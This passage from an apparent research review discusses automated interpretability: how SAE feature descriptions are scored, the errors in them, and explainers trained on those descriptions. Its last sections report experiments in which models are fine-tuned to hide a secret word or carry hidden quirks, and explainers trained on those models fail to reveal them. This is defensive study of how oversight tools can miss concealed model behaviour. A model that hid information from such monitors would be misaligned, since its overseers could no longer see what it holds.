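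Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions on 700 passages. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The raters judged only how well a description fitted the passage they were shown, so these correlations don't show that the scores catch overly broad descriptions, which would also fit many other passages.

A description can also score well while missing other concepts that activate the feature. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) scored descriptions of 1,000 random neurons (single units of the network, as opposed to SAE features) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 10% of descriptions with the best simulation scores were only slightly better than average on two other measures. They were worse than average on a third, which falls when unrelated concepts also activate the neuron.

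### Features and meanings without a description

The number of features left without a description depends partly on the texts used for labelling. Paulo and colleagues ran an SAE with 131,000 features on 10 million tokens of web text, and 15% of the features never fired. On a collection closer to the model's training data, only 1% did not fire.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, found that up to 29% of features in some Gemma-2 SAEs were "dead", meaning that Neuronpedia had no text that activated them. They sampled 1,850 dead features and wrote prompts from the words that each feature makes the model more or less likely to produce. The prompts activated 62% of the features from SAEs trained on activations between layers, and 9% of those from SAEs trained on the output of one component within a layer.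 In most successful cases, a start marker and a single token were enough. Under one-of-many sampling, all these features would have a selection rate of zero.

A feature's description can also leave out some of what activates the feature. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) looks for such omissions by giving each feature five descriptions. It groups 1,000 strongly activating passages into five clusters, and Gemini 1.5 Pro describes each cluster separately. Gemini then writes ten texts from each description. The score is how often these texts activate the feature more strongly than control texts do, with 0.5 as chance. The paper tests only 60 features from each model it studies.

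| Features | Best of five descriptions | Average of five | One description from an earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 XL neurons, with descriptions of other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 | not tested |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The best of five descriptions tends to score higher than a single description simply by chance. The best of five borrowed from other neurons scores 0.65, about the same as one description written for the right neuron. The best of five written for the right neuron scores 0.85. Without the best description, the other four average 0.60, compared with 0.49 for the borrowed ones. Neurons therefore seem to have meanings that a single description misses, though most of the extra descriptions fit only moderately well.

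The case is weaker for SAE features, which explainers learn from. For Gemma 2, even the best of five descriptions scored no better than the single description. This may be partly due to the measure, which counts a tie as a failure, because a feature that stays at zero on both texts produces a tie. The five descriptions of a Gemma feature were also more alike than those for any other model tested. That could mean that each feature has only one meaning, but five vague descriptions would also resemble each other.

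### What a feature does to the output

The usual labelling procedure uses only the text that activates a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires on passages about business competition but makes the model write about war when amplified. Together, these observations suggest that the feature stands for things like trade wars and bidding wars, which neither observation shows alone.

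One audit tested descriptions of thousands of SAE features and neurons against both the inputs that activate them and their effects on the model's output. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro used each description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, GPT-4o mini saw three sets of text, each generated while a different feature was amplified, and had to pick the set that matched the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

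For Gemma-2 SAEs on the activations between layers, the standard Neuronpedia descriptions passed the input test about 57% of the time and the output test 49%. Descriptions based only on the words a feature promotes passed the output test 57% of the time but did worse on the input test.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output description was a more general version of the other. For another 23, the two covered different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. In the last two groups, 36 features in all, each description left out something the other contained.

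Whether such an omission counts as an error depends on what the explainer is used for. Someone who wants to know what a passage contains needs the input description, but "business competition" would mislead someone trying to predict the model's next words if the feature makes the model write about war. An explainer trained only on input descriptions gets no training signal for predicting what the model will write, and adding more input descriptions won't provide one.

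### Descriptions that are too general

Puri and colleagues also scored Neuronpedia's descriptions of 1,000 random features from each of two SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and compared them with descriptions generated with their own improved prompts. Their four measures run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | What raises it | Neuronpedia, 16,000 features | Neuronpedia, 65,000 features | Improved prompts, 65,000 features |
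|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | text written from the description activates the feature | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Responsiveness | natural passages with the concept activate it more than others | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Purity | only passages with the concept activate it strongly | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Faithfulness | changing the feature's strength makes the model write about the concept | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

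A clarity of 0.29 is low. It means that a passage written from the description activates the feature more strongly than a random passage only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Descriptions of features in the larger dictionary score worse on every measure, probably because those features are more specific and harder to put into words. The poor results for Meng and colleagues' much larger SAE would fit this trend if it continues.

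Many SAE features had low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity. Puri and colleagues attribute this to descriptions that are close to the right concept but not precise enough. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in "experience under her belt", but its description is just "belt". The judge accepts that description for natural passages that activate the feature, since they all contain the word. A model asked to write new passages about belts will probably write about clothes rather than use the idiom.

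Hand-picked cases from other studies show the same tendency. He and colleagues found a feature that fires on the word "Hates" in film titles, but Neuronpedia describes it as third-person singular verbs. Sentences written from that description failed to activate it. Meng and colleagues found a feature that always activates most strongly on "forever" and whose description refers to "lasting, enduring, eternal states". Each description names either a larger category that contains the right answer or a looser version of it.

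The choice of passages also affects how general the descriptions are. Paulo and colleagues found that if the labelling model is given only the strongest activations, its descriptions are specific but miss weaker activations. If it is given passages from the whole range, its descriptions cover more activations but can be too broad to be informative. Changing this one setting therefore shifts errors in the same direction across a whole dictionary.

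This is strong evidence against symmetric noise, where every wrong description is equally likely. It fits a transition matrix in which specific concepts often get a broader concept's label. But no audit has estimated a row of that matrix, such as how often a feature for French cities gets "places and locations". Without that figure, we can't tell whether the broad description is more common than the right one.

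Puri and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to rate the passages, and the same model writes Neuronpedia's default descriptions. A judge that shares the labelling model's tendencies may accept the same vague phrase, so the responsiveness and purity scores could be too high. Clarity is less affected because the feature's own activations determine the score.

### Shared descriptions

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted how often different features have exactly the same description, using 722 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that human experts had labelled for an earlier project. There are only 235 distinct descriptions, and 82.1% of the features share theirs with at least one other feature. "Plural nouns" is the description of 101 features, and the ten most common descriptions cover 38.9% of the features.

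Most of these descriptions may well be accurate, since a plural-noun feature that fires mainly in scientific texts is still a plural-noun feature. Some annotators recorded such details in separate notes, and 39 of the 70 notes contain hedges like "mostly" or "sometimes". A pipeline that keeps only the short description loses this information.

The figures overstate the problem for an explainer, which usually reads activations from one layer. The 101 plural-noun features come from 18 places in the two models, or about 5.6 per place, and only features from the same place can be active in the same activation. Shared labels therefore affect decoding only when the features come from the same place, as all ten features called "she" do.

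The labelled features also concentrate on a few grammatical topics, such as number and gender, so a random sample from a dictionary would probably have fewer collisions. McCann nevertheless expects machine-written descriptions to collide more often than human ones, because labelling models are given less evidence and the usual scores don't penalise shared descriptions. This may not hold for exact matches, because longer phrases rarely match word for word, even if they mean the same thing. The experts' descriptions average three words, while the language model in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* wrote longer descriptions than a human annotator did for the same passages. Nobody has yet counted collisions in machine-written descriptions at scale.

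Detection can't reveal collisions, as McCann proves for the simplest case. If two features fire on the same test passages and have the same description, they must get the same score, which can be high. McCann proposes, but hasn't run, a test that compares each feature with those that fire on the most similar texts. A judge would see one passage that activates only the first feature and one that activates only its neighbour, then choose which fits the description better. If both features respond to plural nouns, the description "plural nouns" would score about 0.5, which is chance. With eight neighbours per feature and four pairs of passages for each neighbour, the test takes about 32 times as much compute as detection.

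### Random errors and errors that agree

The best available evidence on whether wrong descriptions agree comes from researchers repeating or improving the labelling. Collisions among accurate descriptions don't show whether wrong ones agree.

When Puri and colleagues raised the number of passages shown to the labelling model from 5 to 50, clarity for SAE features rose only from 0.56 to 0.60. A stronger labelling model didn't help much either, with clarity of 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.58 for GPT-4o mini. If most errors came from an unlucky choice of passages, the extra passages should have removed many of them. Chance therefore seems to explain only a small part of the errors, although imprecise scoring could also hide some improvement.

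Gur-Arieh and colleagues generated new descriptions for 1,080 features to check that the published ones were comparable, and found that the two sets matched. This was reassuring for their experiment, but it is a problem for corrections that need several independent labels per feature, because a second run with the same method mostly repeats the first, including its mistakes. Under Liu and colleagues' theory, the two runs would count as little more than one label.

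Neither result shows whether neighbouring features have the same errors, which determines whether an explainer can average those errors out. Errors that recur on every run could still differ between neighbours, and a robust explainer could then correct some of them.

A random sample is poorly suited to testing whether features with similar directions share description errors. Meng and colleagues' audit covered 200 features from a dictionary of 262,000, so hardly any of them will have similar directions, and the 22 inaccurate descriptions it found can't answer this. An audit would have to select groups of features with similar directions, find a correct description for each feature, and count how often the wrong descriptions in a group match. As of December 2026, no published audit appears to have done this.

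### Features that may have no correct description

Noise models assume that a correct description exists, but some of the 155 incoherent features in Meng and colleagues' sample may not have one. Neither a better labelling model nor more labels would help with those. Counting all 155 descriptions as wrong would put the error rate at 88.5%, but that figure would mix bad descriptions with features that may be impossible to describe.

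Some features that seem incoherent have a meaning that the passages don't show. EleutherAI examined one in Pythia that fires on function words and punctuation with no visible pattern. It makes the model more likely to write "her" and "she", so its meaning lies in its effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found a similar feature in Gemma 2 9B that promotes words about reputation. Their intervention scores were slightly higher on average for features with low fuzzing scores, which suggests that such cases are not isolated. Other features may depend on text further back than the passages given to the labelling model, which are only 32 tokens long in Paulo and colleagues' work.

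Nobody has tested how many of the 155 features would become describable with longer passages or with evidence from the output. An explainer could learn a feature's hidden meaning from better labels. If the feature has no single meaning, the best target would be a list of the things that activate it or a statement that there is no clear pattern, and Neuronpedia's short descriptions rarely contain either.

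Even when the passages that activate a feature are coherent, they don't prove that the network uses the feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well as those for trained models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the network was trained but parts of the SAE were random, and the interpretability score was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. A description can thus be right about which texts activate a feature even when the feature plays no part in what the model has learned. An explainer trained on that description would report a real pattern in the text as if it were a concept the model uses.

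## Comparisons of trained explainers with the labels they learned from

Pepper et al., Li et al. and He et al. all report that explainers trained on faulty descriptions can describe held-out features better than the labelling model did. Because the explainers weren't trained on descriptions of these features, they can't have memorised the errors in them. The comparisons therefore test only whether the labelling model's general tendencies carry over to the explainers.

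### A frozen model with a small trained adapter

Pepper and colleagues train only an adapter, which transforms a feature's direction $v$ before the frozen language model reads it in place of a word's embedding (the vector that normally represents the word at the model's input). They compared adapters of increasing size on Llama-3.1-8B, using features from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs, with Neuronpedia's descriptions as targets:

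| Adapter | Output for $v$ | Trained values | Loss on held-out features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $v$ | 0 | 4.83 |
| Scale | $\alpha v$ | 1 | 4.54 |
| Scale and bias | $\alpha v + b$ | 4,097 | 1.79 |
| Scale, bias and a matrix of rank 64 | $\alpha v + Mv + b$ | 528,000 | 1.62 |
| Full matrix and bias | $Wv + b$ | 16.8 million | 1.74 |

Adding the bias vector $b$ lowers the loss by 2.76, about 85% of the total improvement. But $b$ is the same for every feature, so it carries no information about any particular one. Most of the improvement therefore comes from learning what descriptions look like in general.

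The full matrix is the only adapter here that can transform every direction differently, and the only one that memorised its training pairs. The rank-64 matrix $M$ can apply different transformations along only 64 directions.

### Hit rates at three model sizes

Pepper and colleagues compare descriptions by generation scoring, in which the model under study writes very short conversations from each description. A conversation is a hit if the feature is active anywhere in it. The adapter describes each feature six times, with the vector multiplied by a different scale each time. The researchers then retest the description with the most hits on new conversations, so that a lucky first round doesn't inflate its score.

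The original labels also get six attempts, either as six copies, which score the same as the label alone, or as the label plus five paraphrases. These results are for the scale-and-bias adapter, trained each time on other features of the same kind. Two rows use SAEs from Goodfire, an interpretability company that publishes its own descriptions.

| Model and features | Adapter | Label and five paraphrases | Label alone | No adapter |
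|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, Goodfire | 71.4% | 63.4% | 54.8% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Goodfire | 62.8% | 62.2% | 59.0% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Scope | 49.2% | 44.7% | 41.9% | 31.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Gemma Scope | 38.9% | 39.1% | 32.6% | 28.5% |

The adapter outperforms the label alone in every row. It clearly outperforms the paraphrased labels in two rows and ties with them in the other two. The largest gain is at 70 billion parameters, where the adapter also found a description with at least one hit for 83% of features, compared with 80% for the paraphrased labels.

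On detection scoring, however, the original labels did slightly better than the best adapter on Llama Scope features, scoring 0.821 against 0.814, where 1 is perfect. The adapter's descriptions are thus better for writing text that activates a feature, but slightly worse for recognising such text.

For one held-out Goodfire feature, the trained model's description was much more accurate than the label. The label, "The assistant should complete a code snippet", is shared by 51 features, and only 2% of the conversations written from it activated this one. Without an adapter, the model described the feature as a small hill or mound of earth. With an adapter, it wrote "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", and 100% of the conversations written from that description activated the feature. Most of the other 50 features with this label were presumably in the training set, since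 only about a tenth were held out, yet the model didn't repeat the label.

Pepper and colleagues say they picked this example because it is striking, and they also count similar cases. For 30 of the 4,541 held-out Goodfire features of the 8B model, none of the label's wordings produced a hit in ten conversations, while at least one adapter description produced ten hits. For Llama Scope, the count was 87 of 3,243. They don't report for how many features the label succeeded and the adapter failed, so these counts can't show how often training made a description worse.

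### The effect of choosing among six descriptions

The adapter's advantage depends heavily on testing six descriptions and keeping the best. The evidence comes from an experiment on writing style, in which Pepper and colleagues converted the Goodfire labels to capital letters and trained a new adapter on them. They report its hit rate at each scale for 1,000 features of the 8B model:

| Scale | Outputs in capitals | Hit rate |
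|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 12.6% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 28.3% |
| 1.3 | 99.4% | 40.7% |
| 2.1 | 80.1% | 42.8% |
| 3.4 | 16.8% | 38.5% |
| 5.5 | 1.4% | 24.6% |
| Best of the six for each feature | 58.2% | 60.7% |

At the best single scale, the hit rate is 42.8%, well below the 59.0% for the label alone. The capitals probably don't explain this, because the ordinary adapter's best-of-six score on the same features was only one point higher, at 61.8%. A user who takes one description from the 8B adapter without testing it would therefore probably do better with the original label. There are no single-scale figures at 70B, so it is unknown whether this is true there.

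Comparing six paraphrases of a label with descriptions generated at six scales is uneven, because changing the scale can change a description's meaning, while paraphrasing preserves the label's meaning. Descriptions are broad at low scales, where the bias dominates, and become specific as the scale increases and the feature's direction dominates, until the text breaks down.

For one feature of the 70B model, the best description for detection was "Technical explanations of how software systems work", at a scale of 0.8. The best description for generation concerned embedded and operating systems, at a scale of 8.9. Each description scored zero on the test where the other did best. This is an extreme case, but the best description for generation came from the higher scale for 17 of the 20 features where the two tests disagreed most. Choosing by hit rate therefore tends to select specific descriptions,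 even if they are too narrow.

The test may also favour the adapter because the same model writes the descriptions and the conversations. It may interpret its own wording more reliably than the wording of the separate model that wrote the labels.

He et al. provide some evidence on imitation without this kind of selection. They trained a Llama-3.1-8B explainer on Neuronpedia descriptions, then gave it two rounds of feedback from the features' activations. Its scores were lowest before any feedback. The first round raised the accuracy of text written from its descriptions by 26%. If that means percentage points, as it does for the other gains they report, imitation alone scored no higher than the Neuronpedia descriptions. The final explainer reached 58% and 52% on the two layers tested, compared with 34% and 28% for the Neuronpedia descriptions, but much of that gain comes from the feedback.

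### A small lead on a simulator

Li and colleagues compared explainers with labels on 1,550 held-out features of Llama-3.1-8B. They did not choose among several outputs. They scored the descriptions by simulation and multiplied the correlations by 100.

| Source of the description | Simulator score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained through small added matrices | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights trained | 45.1 |
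| Original Neuronpedia label | 43.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all weights trained | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, all weights trained | 40.6 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, best of five scales | 36.4 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 33.7 |

The best explainers score about two points higher than the labels, with standard errors of 0.7 to 0.8 on each score. Two others score below the labels, so training on the labels doesn't guarantee an improvement over them.

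The language model that simulated the activations had learned from Neuronpedia labels. If the labelling model often writes "places and locations" for French-city features, a simulator trained on its labels can learn to predict activations on French cities from that phrase. The description would then score well even though it would mislead a human reader. The original labels benefit from this too, but the explainer may benefit more because it tends to produce the most typical wording, which the simulator saw most often in training. A two-point lead could partly reflect this advantage. Scoring with a simulator trained on descriptions from another source would help show whether it does.

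Li and colleagues also had a language model judge how closely each output matched its label, then examined 100 outputs that received the lowest possible score. They attributed 43.5% of these mismatches to ambiguous or incorrect labels. For example, one feature fires on phrases such as "rather than", but its label refers to technical terms about computational processes. The explainer wrote "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts". They attributed about 27% of the mismatches to the explainer, 18% to features that are active too rarely to characterise, and 11% to errors by the judge.

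This shows that an explainer can avoid a wrong label's error, but not how often it repeats one, because the sample includes only cases where the explainer and label disagree. If both had written "places and locations" for a French-city feature, the judge would have given the output full marks and the sample would not have included it.

The main score used by Meng and colleagues has the same limitation. It is the share of outputs that a judge finds to agree with the filtered Neuronpedia label, including broader or narrower versions of the same concept. Their best explainer agreed with 52.3% of labels that passed the training filter and 56.1% of those that passed a stricter one. An explainer scores higher by copying a wrong label than by giving a correct description that contradicts it, so Meng and colleagues don't treat the score as a measure of correctness.

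### Habits learned from the labels

In theory, an explainer too small to memorise individual errors can still learn a pattern shared by all the labels. The experiment with capital letters confirms this for a harmless pattern, because the adapter, with only 4,097 trained values, learned to write in capitals about features that were not in its training data.

The bias vector also encodes content that an adapter writes by default when the input gives it nothing to describe. When Pepper and colleagues gave their adapters a vector of zeros, which leaves only the bias, the one trained on Llama Scope wrote "references to specific locations and their characteristics". The Goodfire adapter wrote "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives". An adapter trained on topics from Wikipedia named the Russian composer of the opera *Eugene Onegin*.

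A default isn't an error in itself, and the feature's direction can override it. But a preference for broad categories could carry over to new features the same way the capitals did. Raising the scale would weaken that preference but make the text less coherent.

An explainer that predicts labels more accurately can also write worse descriptions. On Gemma features, adding a rank-64 matrix to the scale-and-bias adapter lowered the adapter's loss on held-out labels from 2.01 to 1.88, but its hit rate fell from 38.9% to 32.8%. On Llama Scope, the same change lowered the loss from 1.79 to 1.62 and the hit rate from 49.2% to 47.8%, although detection improved. The larger adapter may have learned more of the labelling model's habits, or it may respond differently to changes in scale. Either way, choosing an explainer by its loss on held-out labels can favour the one whose descriptions activate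 their features less often.

### Averaging or prior knowledge

Pepper and colleagues explain the gain over the labels by comparing it to regression. A line fitted through many noisy points can be closer to the truth than the individual points, and an adapter trained on thousands of descriptions could likewise be more accurate than any one of them. This works only if the errors cancel, as the analysis of neighbouring features showed.

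Some of their results suggest another source of accuracy. The adapter trained on Goodfire features had a hit rate of 50.1% on Llama Scope features, compared with 41.9% for the Llama Scope labels. It had never seen those labels, so it can't have averaged out their errors. It could have averaged out errors in the Goodfire labels, or learned from them how to get the frozen model to express what that model already represents.

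The Wikipedia adapter makes the second possibility more plausible. It learned only from topic vectors, not SAE features, yet its hit rate on Llama Scope was 41.1%, almost equal to that of the labels. It did less well on Goodfire features, with 49.7% against 59.0%. The finding doesn't extend to Gemma, where the Wikipedia adapters scored between 16.5% and 26.1%, below the 28.5% of the model without an adapter.

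The small amount of training data needed is further evidence that the explainers use prior knowledge. Li and colleagues' explainer reached 80% of its final simulator score on held-out features after training on 1,024 features per layer, less than 1% of the available training set. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, training on 1,500 descriptions raised agreement with labels that passed the stricter filter from 1.2% to 41.3%, and another 46,500 raised it to 56.1%. With so few examples, an explainer has little opportunity to average over the labels of similar features. The low score for copying the most similar feature's label also suggests that a typical feature has no neighbour with the same correct description.

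Larger models may simply have more knowledge to express. Pepper and colleagues trained adapters on topic vectors from four Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. As model size increased, the adapters improved faster at identifying the topics than the models did at describing them when asked directly. This fits the larger gain over labels at 70B. However, the 70B model's Goodfire labels were also easier to beat because they had a lower hit rate than the 8B model's.

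The distinction matters when many labels share the same error. Averaging can't remove such an error, but a model's prior knowledge comes from outside the labels, so in principle it could correct it. Training on thousands of labels that repeat the error works against this correction, and none of these experiments measures which effect is stronger.

### Several labels for one vector

Pepper and colleagues also varied the number of labels per vector to find out why the full-matrix adapter overfitted on SAE features but worked best on topic vectors. This experiment superficially resembles one-of-many sampling. With a single fixed scale, the adapter identified the right topic among about 50,000 for 82.9% of held-out topic vectors. The number of labels was a possible explanation because each topic vector had about 17 and each SAE feature had only one.

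Two experiments ruled out having only one label per vector as the cause of the overfitting. When each topic vector had only one label, the article title, the loss on held-out topics kept falling throughout training. When each Goodfire feature had six labels (the original and five paraphrases), the adapter still overfitted. Its loss on held-out features was lowest about 36% of the way through the first pass over the data and then rose.

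Their remaining explanation is that a full matrix can map tens of thousands of widely spread directions almost independently, like entries in a lookup table, but has much less freedom when the inputs lie in a small subspace. Over 90% of the variation among topic vectors lies in about 200 dimensions, while SAE directions span nearly all 4,096.

Paraphrases are a poor test of one-of-many sampling, but they are relevant to whether more labels can correct errors. Five paraphrases of "names of months" will also be about months, so they add no more evidence about the feature than copies would. The experiment didn't include six descriptions written independently from different passages, which would have been a better test.

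### Full activations

Li and colleagues also tested their explainers outside the training data, on full activations from ordinary web text. Their best explainer scored 50.6, against 43.3 for the untrained model with the best of five scales and 38.9 for the label of the most similar SAE feature. They could not include a correct label in the comparison because full activations have none.

They also tested the explainers on differences between two activations from sentences that differ only in their subject, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". The best explainer scored 34.0, while the untrained model scored 21.0.

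These scores don't measure coverage of the active set. The simulator test treats the whole activation $h$ as one direction and measures how strongly other activations point along it. For the activation at "hearing", that strength is

$$5a + 3b + 2c + d$$

where $a$ to $d$ measure how far another activation points along the directions of features A to D. Assume that the four directions are perpendicular and of equal length, and that $a$ to $d$ vary independently and by the same amount. A simulator that predicts $a$ perfectly and ignores the rest would then have a correlation of

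$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{5^2+3^2+2^2+1^2}} \approx 0.80$$

with the true values. The description "court hearings and trials" could thus score 80 while naming only one of four active features. For 80 equally strong features, the same calculation gives a score of 11. A high score therefore suggests that the description captures a dominant part of the activation, or something that many of its features have in common.

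Pepper and colleagues looked for a hidden concept called the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that connects the two steps of a question. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct completes "The author of the novel *The Republic* was born in the city of" with "Athens" without mentioning Plato, the bridge entity. They selected 500 such questions that the model could answer immediately and whose bridge entity it could identify, then generated descriptions of its activations at every layer and at 20 token positions.

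| Explainer | Questions with the bridge entity named at least once |
|---|---|
| Adapter trained on Wikipedia topics | 91.0% |
| Adapter trained on Llama Scope features | 66.4% |
| No adapter | 56.4% |

These figures come from about 6,400 descriptions per question, and a question counted as a success if even one description named the bridge entity. On questions where both the Wikipedia adapter and the model without an adapter succeeded, the adapter named the entity in 4.26% of its descriptions and the model alone did so in 0.38%. That is an elevenfold improvement, but a user would still need about 23 descriptions on average to see the entity once, and would have to recognise it among the others. The test also didn't measure how often the adapter named people or places that played no part in the model's reasoning.

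The adapter trained on SAE features often named the current token instead of anything more abstract. Pepper and colleagues attribute this to its training data, since many SAE features respond to a single token and are described that way. Those descriptions may be entirely correct. The adapter's tendency to name tokens comes from which concepts its labels cover, so correcting wrong labels wouldn't change it.

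Meng and colleagues tested a simpler mixture by combining two feature directions in equal proportions. Combining features for river names and overflowing produced "river overflow", and combining features for enthusiasm and coffee produced "love of coffee". Although it was trained only on single directions, their explainer can sometimes name both parts of a sum. These are selected examples with no success rate, and two features are far fewer than the 80 or so in a real activation.

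### Regression and inheritance

Meng and colleagues are more cautious than Pepper's group. They warn about inherited errors and advise checking the explainer's outputs independently. But they also show outputs that seem better than the labels, such as "forever" for the feature labelled as lasting and eternal states.

The two positions are compatible because they concern different errors. The regression argument applies to scattered errors, where the other descriptions are mostly right. The warning applies to errors an explainer can learn as a rule, such as naming the broad topic, and to individual errors it memorises. Neither group separated these kinds of error in its results.

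A higher average hit rate doesn't show whether the adapter also learned errors shared by groups of labels. At 70B, the hit rate rose from 63.4% for the paraphrased labels to 71.4% for the adapter. These averages could include a fifth of features whose labels share an error that the adapter learned, lowering the hit rate on them from 30% to 10%, if the hit rate on the remaining features rose from about 72% to 87%. This breakdown is hypothetical, but the published averages don't rule it out.

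He et al. come closest to measuring a shared defect directly. They compared how similar 2,000 held-out features were in direction with how similar their descriptions were. Their measure of how often dissimilar features get similar descriptions was 15.9% for Neuronpedia and 3.7% for their final explainer. That explainer had also learned from the features' activations, and they don't report the measure for the version trained only on labels, so the improvement doesn't show that training on labels alone removes shared descriptions.

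## Experiments on answers that omit or cannot know something

The researchers in these comparisons did not know in advance which labels were faulty. Two studies of question-answering explainers used a more controlled design, in which researchers planted a concept in the model under study, knowing that none of the explainer's training answers would refer to it.

### A secret word that no answer mentions

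In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which the model gives clues about a secret word (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) but never says it. They then trained an explainer on the activations of each copy, using the recipe of Karvonen and colleagues. They used the same texts, questions and answers for every explainer, so only the model that supplied the activations differed.

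The explainer trained on the "moon" model's activations was worse at naming "moon" than explainers trained on the other copies. The table shows how often each kind of explainer named the exact word, for copies trained only on the guessing game. The figures are averages calculated from the paper's results for the five words.

| Prompt given to the model with the secret | Explainer trained on the ordinary model | Trained on a model with a different word | Trained on a model with the same word |
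|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Asks it to think of the word silently | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Tries to extract the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| Asks for a hint, with a fixed neutral reply | 68% | 4% | under 1% |
| Asks about something unrelated | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper presents 94%, 71% and 35% as averages over all kinds of prompts, but its detailed results give these figures only for hint requests.

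Only part of the loss is specific to the secret word. For hint requests, an explainer trained on any secret-keeping model loses 23 points, and one trained on a model with the same word loses another 36. With a fixed neutral reply such as "I understand", explainers trained on a different word lose nearly as much as those trained on the same word.

The effect is weaker in other settings. When half of the fine-tuning data was ordinary conversation, the three hint figures were 78%, 73% and 66%. For models that refuse to discuss the secret instead of giving clues, they were 44%, 39% and 37%.

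Bersia and Gaintseva also trained a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon". On hint requests, the explainer trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a probability of 0.01, while the ordinary explainer gave it 0.06. The explainer trained on "moon" gave "moon" 0.14, while the ordinary explainer gave it 0.32. Each explainer's probability for the other word was closer to the ordinary explainer's, so the blind spot depends on which word the explainer was trained on, not on which model it reads.

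### Whether the explainer still holds the word

The explainer might fail because training removed the secret word from its internal states, or because it no longer turns those states into the right answer. To find out which, Bersia and Gaintseva trained probes (simple classifiers) to identify the word from those states. On hint requests, the probes were right about 93% of the time near the end of the network, compared with 20% for guessing. This matched the probes' accuracy on the ordinary explainer.

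However, a probe can succeed without detecting the word itself, because fine-tuning also changes each model's activations in other ways, and the training and test examples came from the same models. With fixed neutral replies, the probes were almost always right, even in explainers that hardly ever named the word.

A second experiment gives better evidence. Bersia and Gaintseva cancelled the explainer's training in six of its 36 layers at a time and measured the probability of the secret word. Cancelling it in layers 18 to 23 multiplied the probability by 1.5 to 3. For "flag" it rose from 0.25 to 0.73, which would be hard to explain if the explainer no longer held the word. They didn't repeat the test on explainers trained on a different word, so part of the rise may be unrelated to the blind spot.

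The explainer's confidence does not reveal the failure. On hints about "leaf", the explainer trained on that word gave its top answer an average probability of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the ordinary explainer. But it gave "leaf" less than half the probability that the ordinary explainer did.

### Two quirks and a proposed cause

Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern for behaviours, in a study published on the forum LessWrong. They used versions of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, that had either a preference for Italian food or a fixation on military submarines. For each quirk, they trained an explainer on one of seven versions, which had been trained by different methods. A language model was then given the explainers' outputs on ordinary prompts and asked to identify the quirk.

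The Italian-food explainer was consistently worse at revealing a preference for Italian food than the submarine explainer or one trained on the ordinary model. The submarine explainer was likewise worse than the other two at revealing the submarine quirk. Each was about as good as the ordinary model's explainer at revealing the other quirk. Fornasiere and colleagues also repeated the secret-word experiment on Gemma-2-9B, and explainers again did worst on the word from their own training.

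They offer an explanation that they call speculative. An activation consists roughly of a constant part and a part that depends on the text. The training answers are about the text, so mentioning the constant part makes the answer worse in every training example, and the explainer learns to ignore that part. If the quirk is present throughout training, the explainer learns to ignore it too.

This resembles a selection rate of zero, where training teaches an explainer that an active feature never occurs. The match isn't exact, because some training texts are about the moon and their answers mention it. To calculate what the explainer should learn from both kinds of text, suppose the "moon" direction has a strength of 4 in texts about the moon and 0 in all others, and that fine-tuning on the secret word adds 3 to it in every text.

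| Explainer trained on | Other texts | Texts about the moon | Midpoint between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Model with the secret word "moon" | 3 | 7 | 5 |

If each explainer answers "moon" when an activation's strength is above its midpoint, only the first gives that answer at a strength of 4.5, but both do at 6. The second explainer's answer at 4.5 is the best one given its training data, in which that strength is closer to texts unrelated to the moon. This account predicts a partial blind spot that is worst where the model uses the word least, as with the neutral replies. It doesn't explain why explainers trained on a different word also lose accuracy. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that these explainers have learned to ignore secret-keeping itself, which all the models share.

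Some of Bersia and Gaintseva's other measurements support this account. They subtracted the ordinary model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's and passed the difference through the output layer to rank all 151,936 tokens. On unrelated prompts, four of the five words ranked between about 350th and 3,800th in models trained only on the guessing game. When half the training data was ordinary conversation, the same four words ranked below 20,000th, and the part of the blind spot specific to the word shrank from 36 points to 7. On hint requests, the words ranked about equally high with either training set.

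So the blind spot is large when the word leaves a trace in unrelated text and small otherwise, except for "book". That word ranked about 47,000th on unrelated prompts even without the ordinary conversations, yet its blind spot was almost as large as the others.

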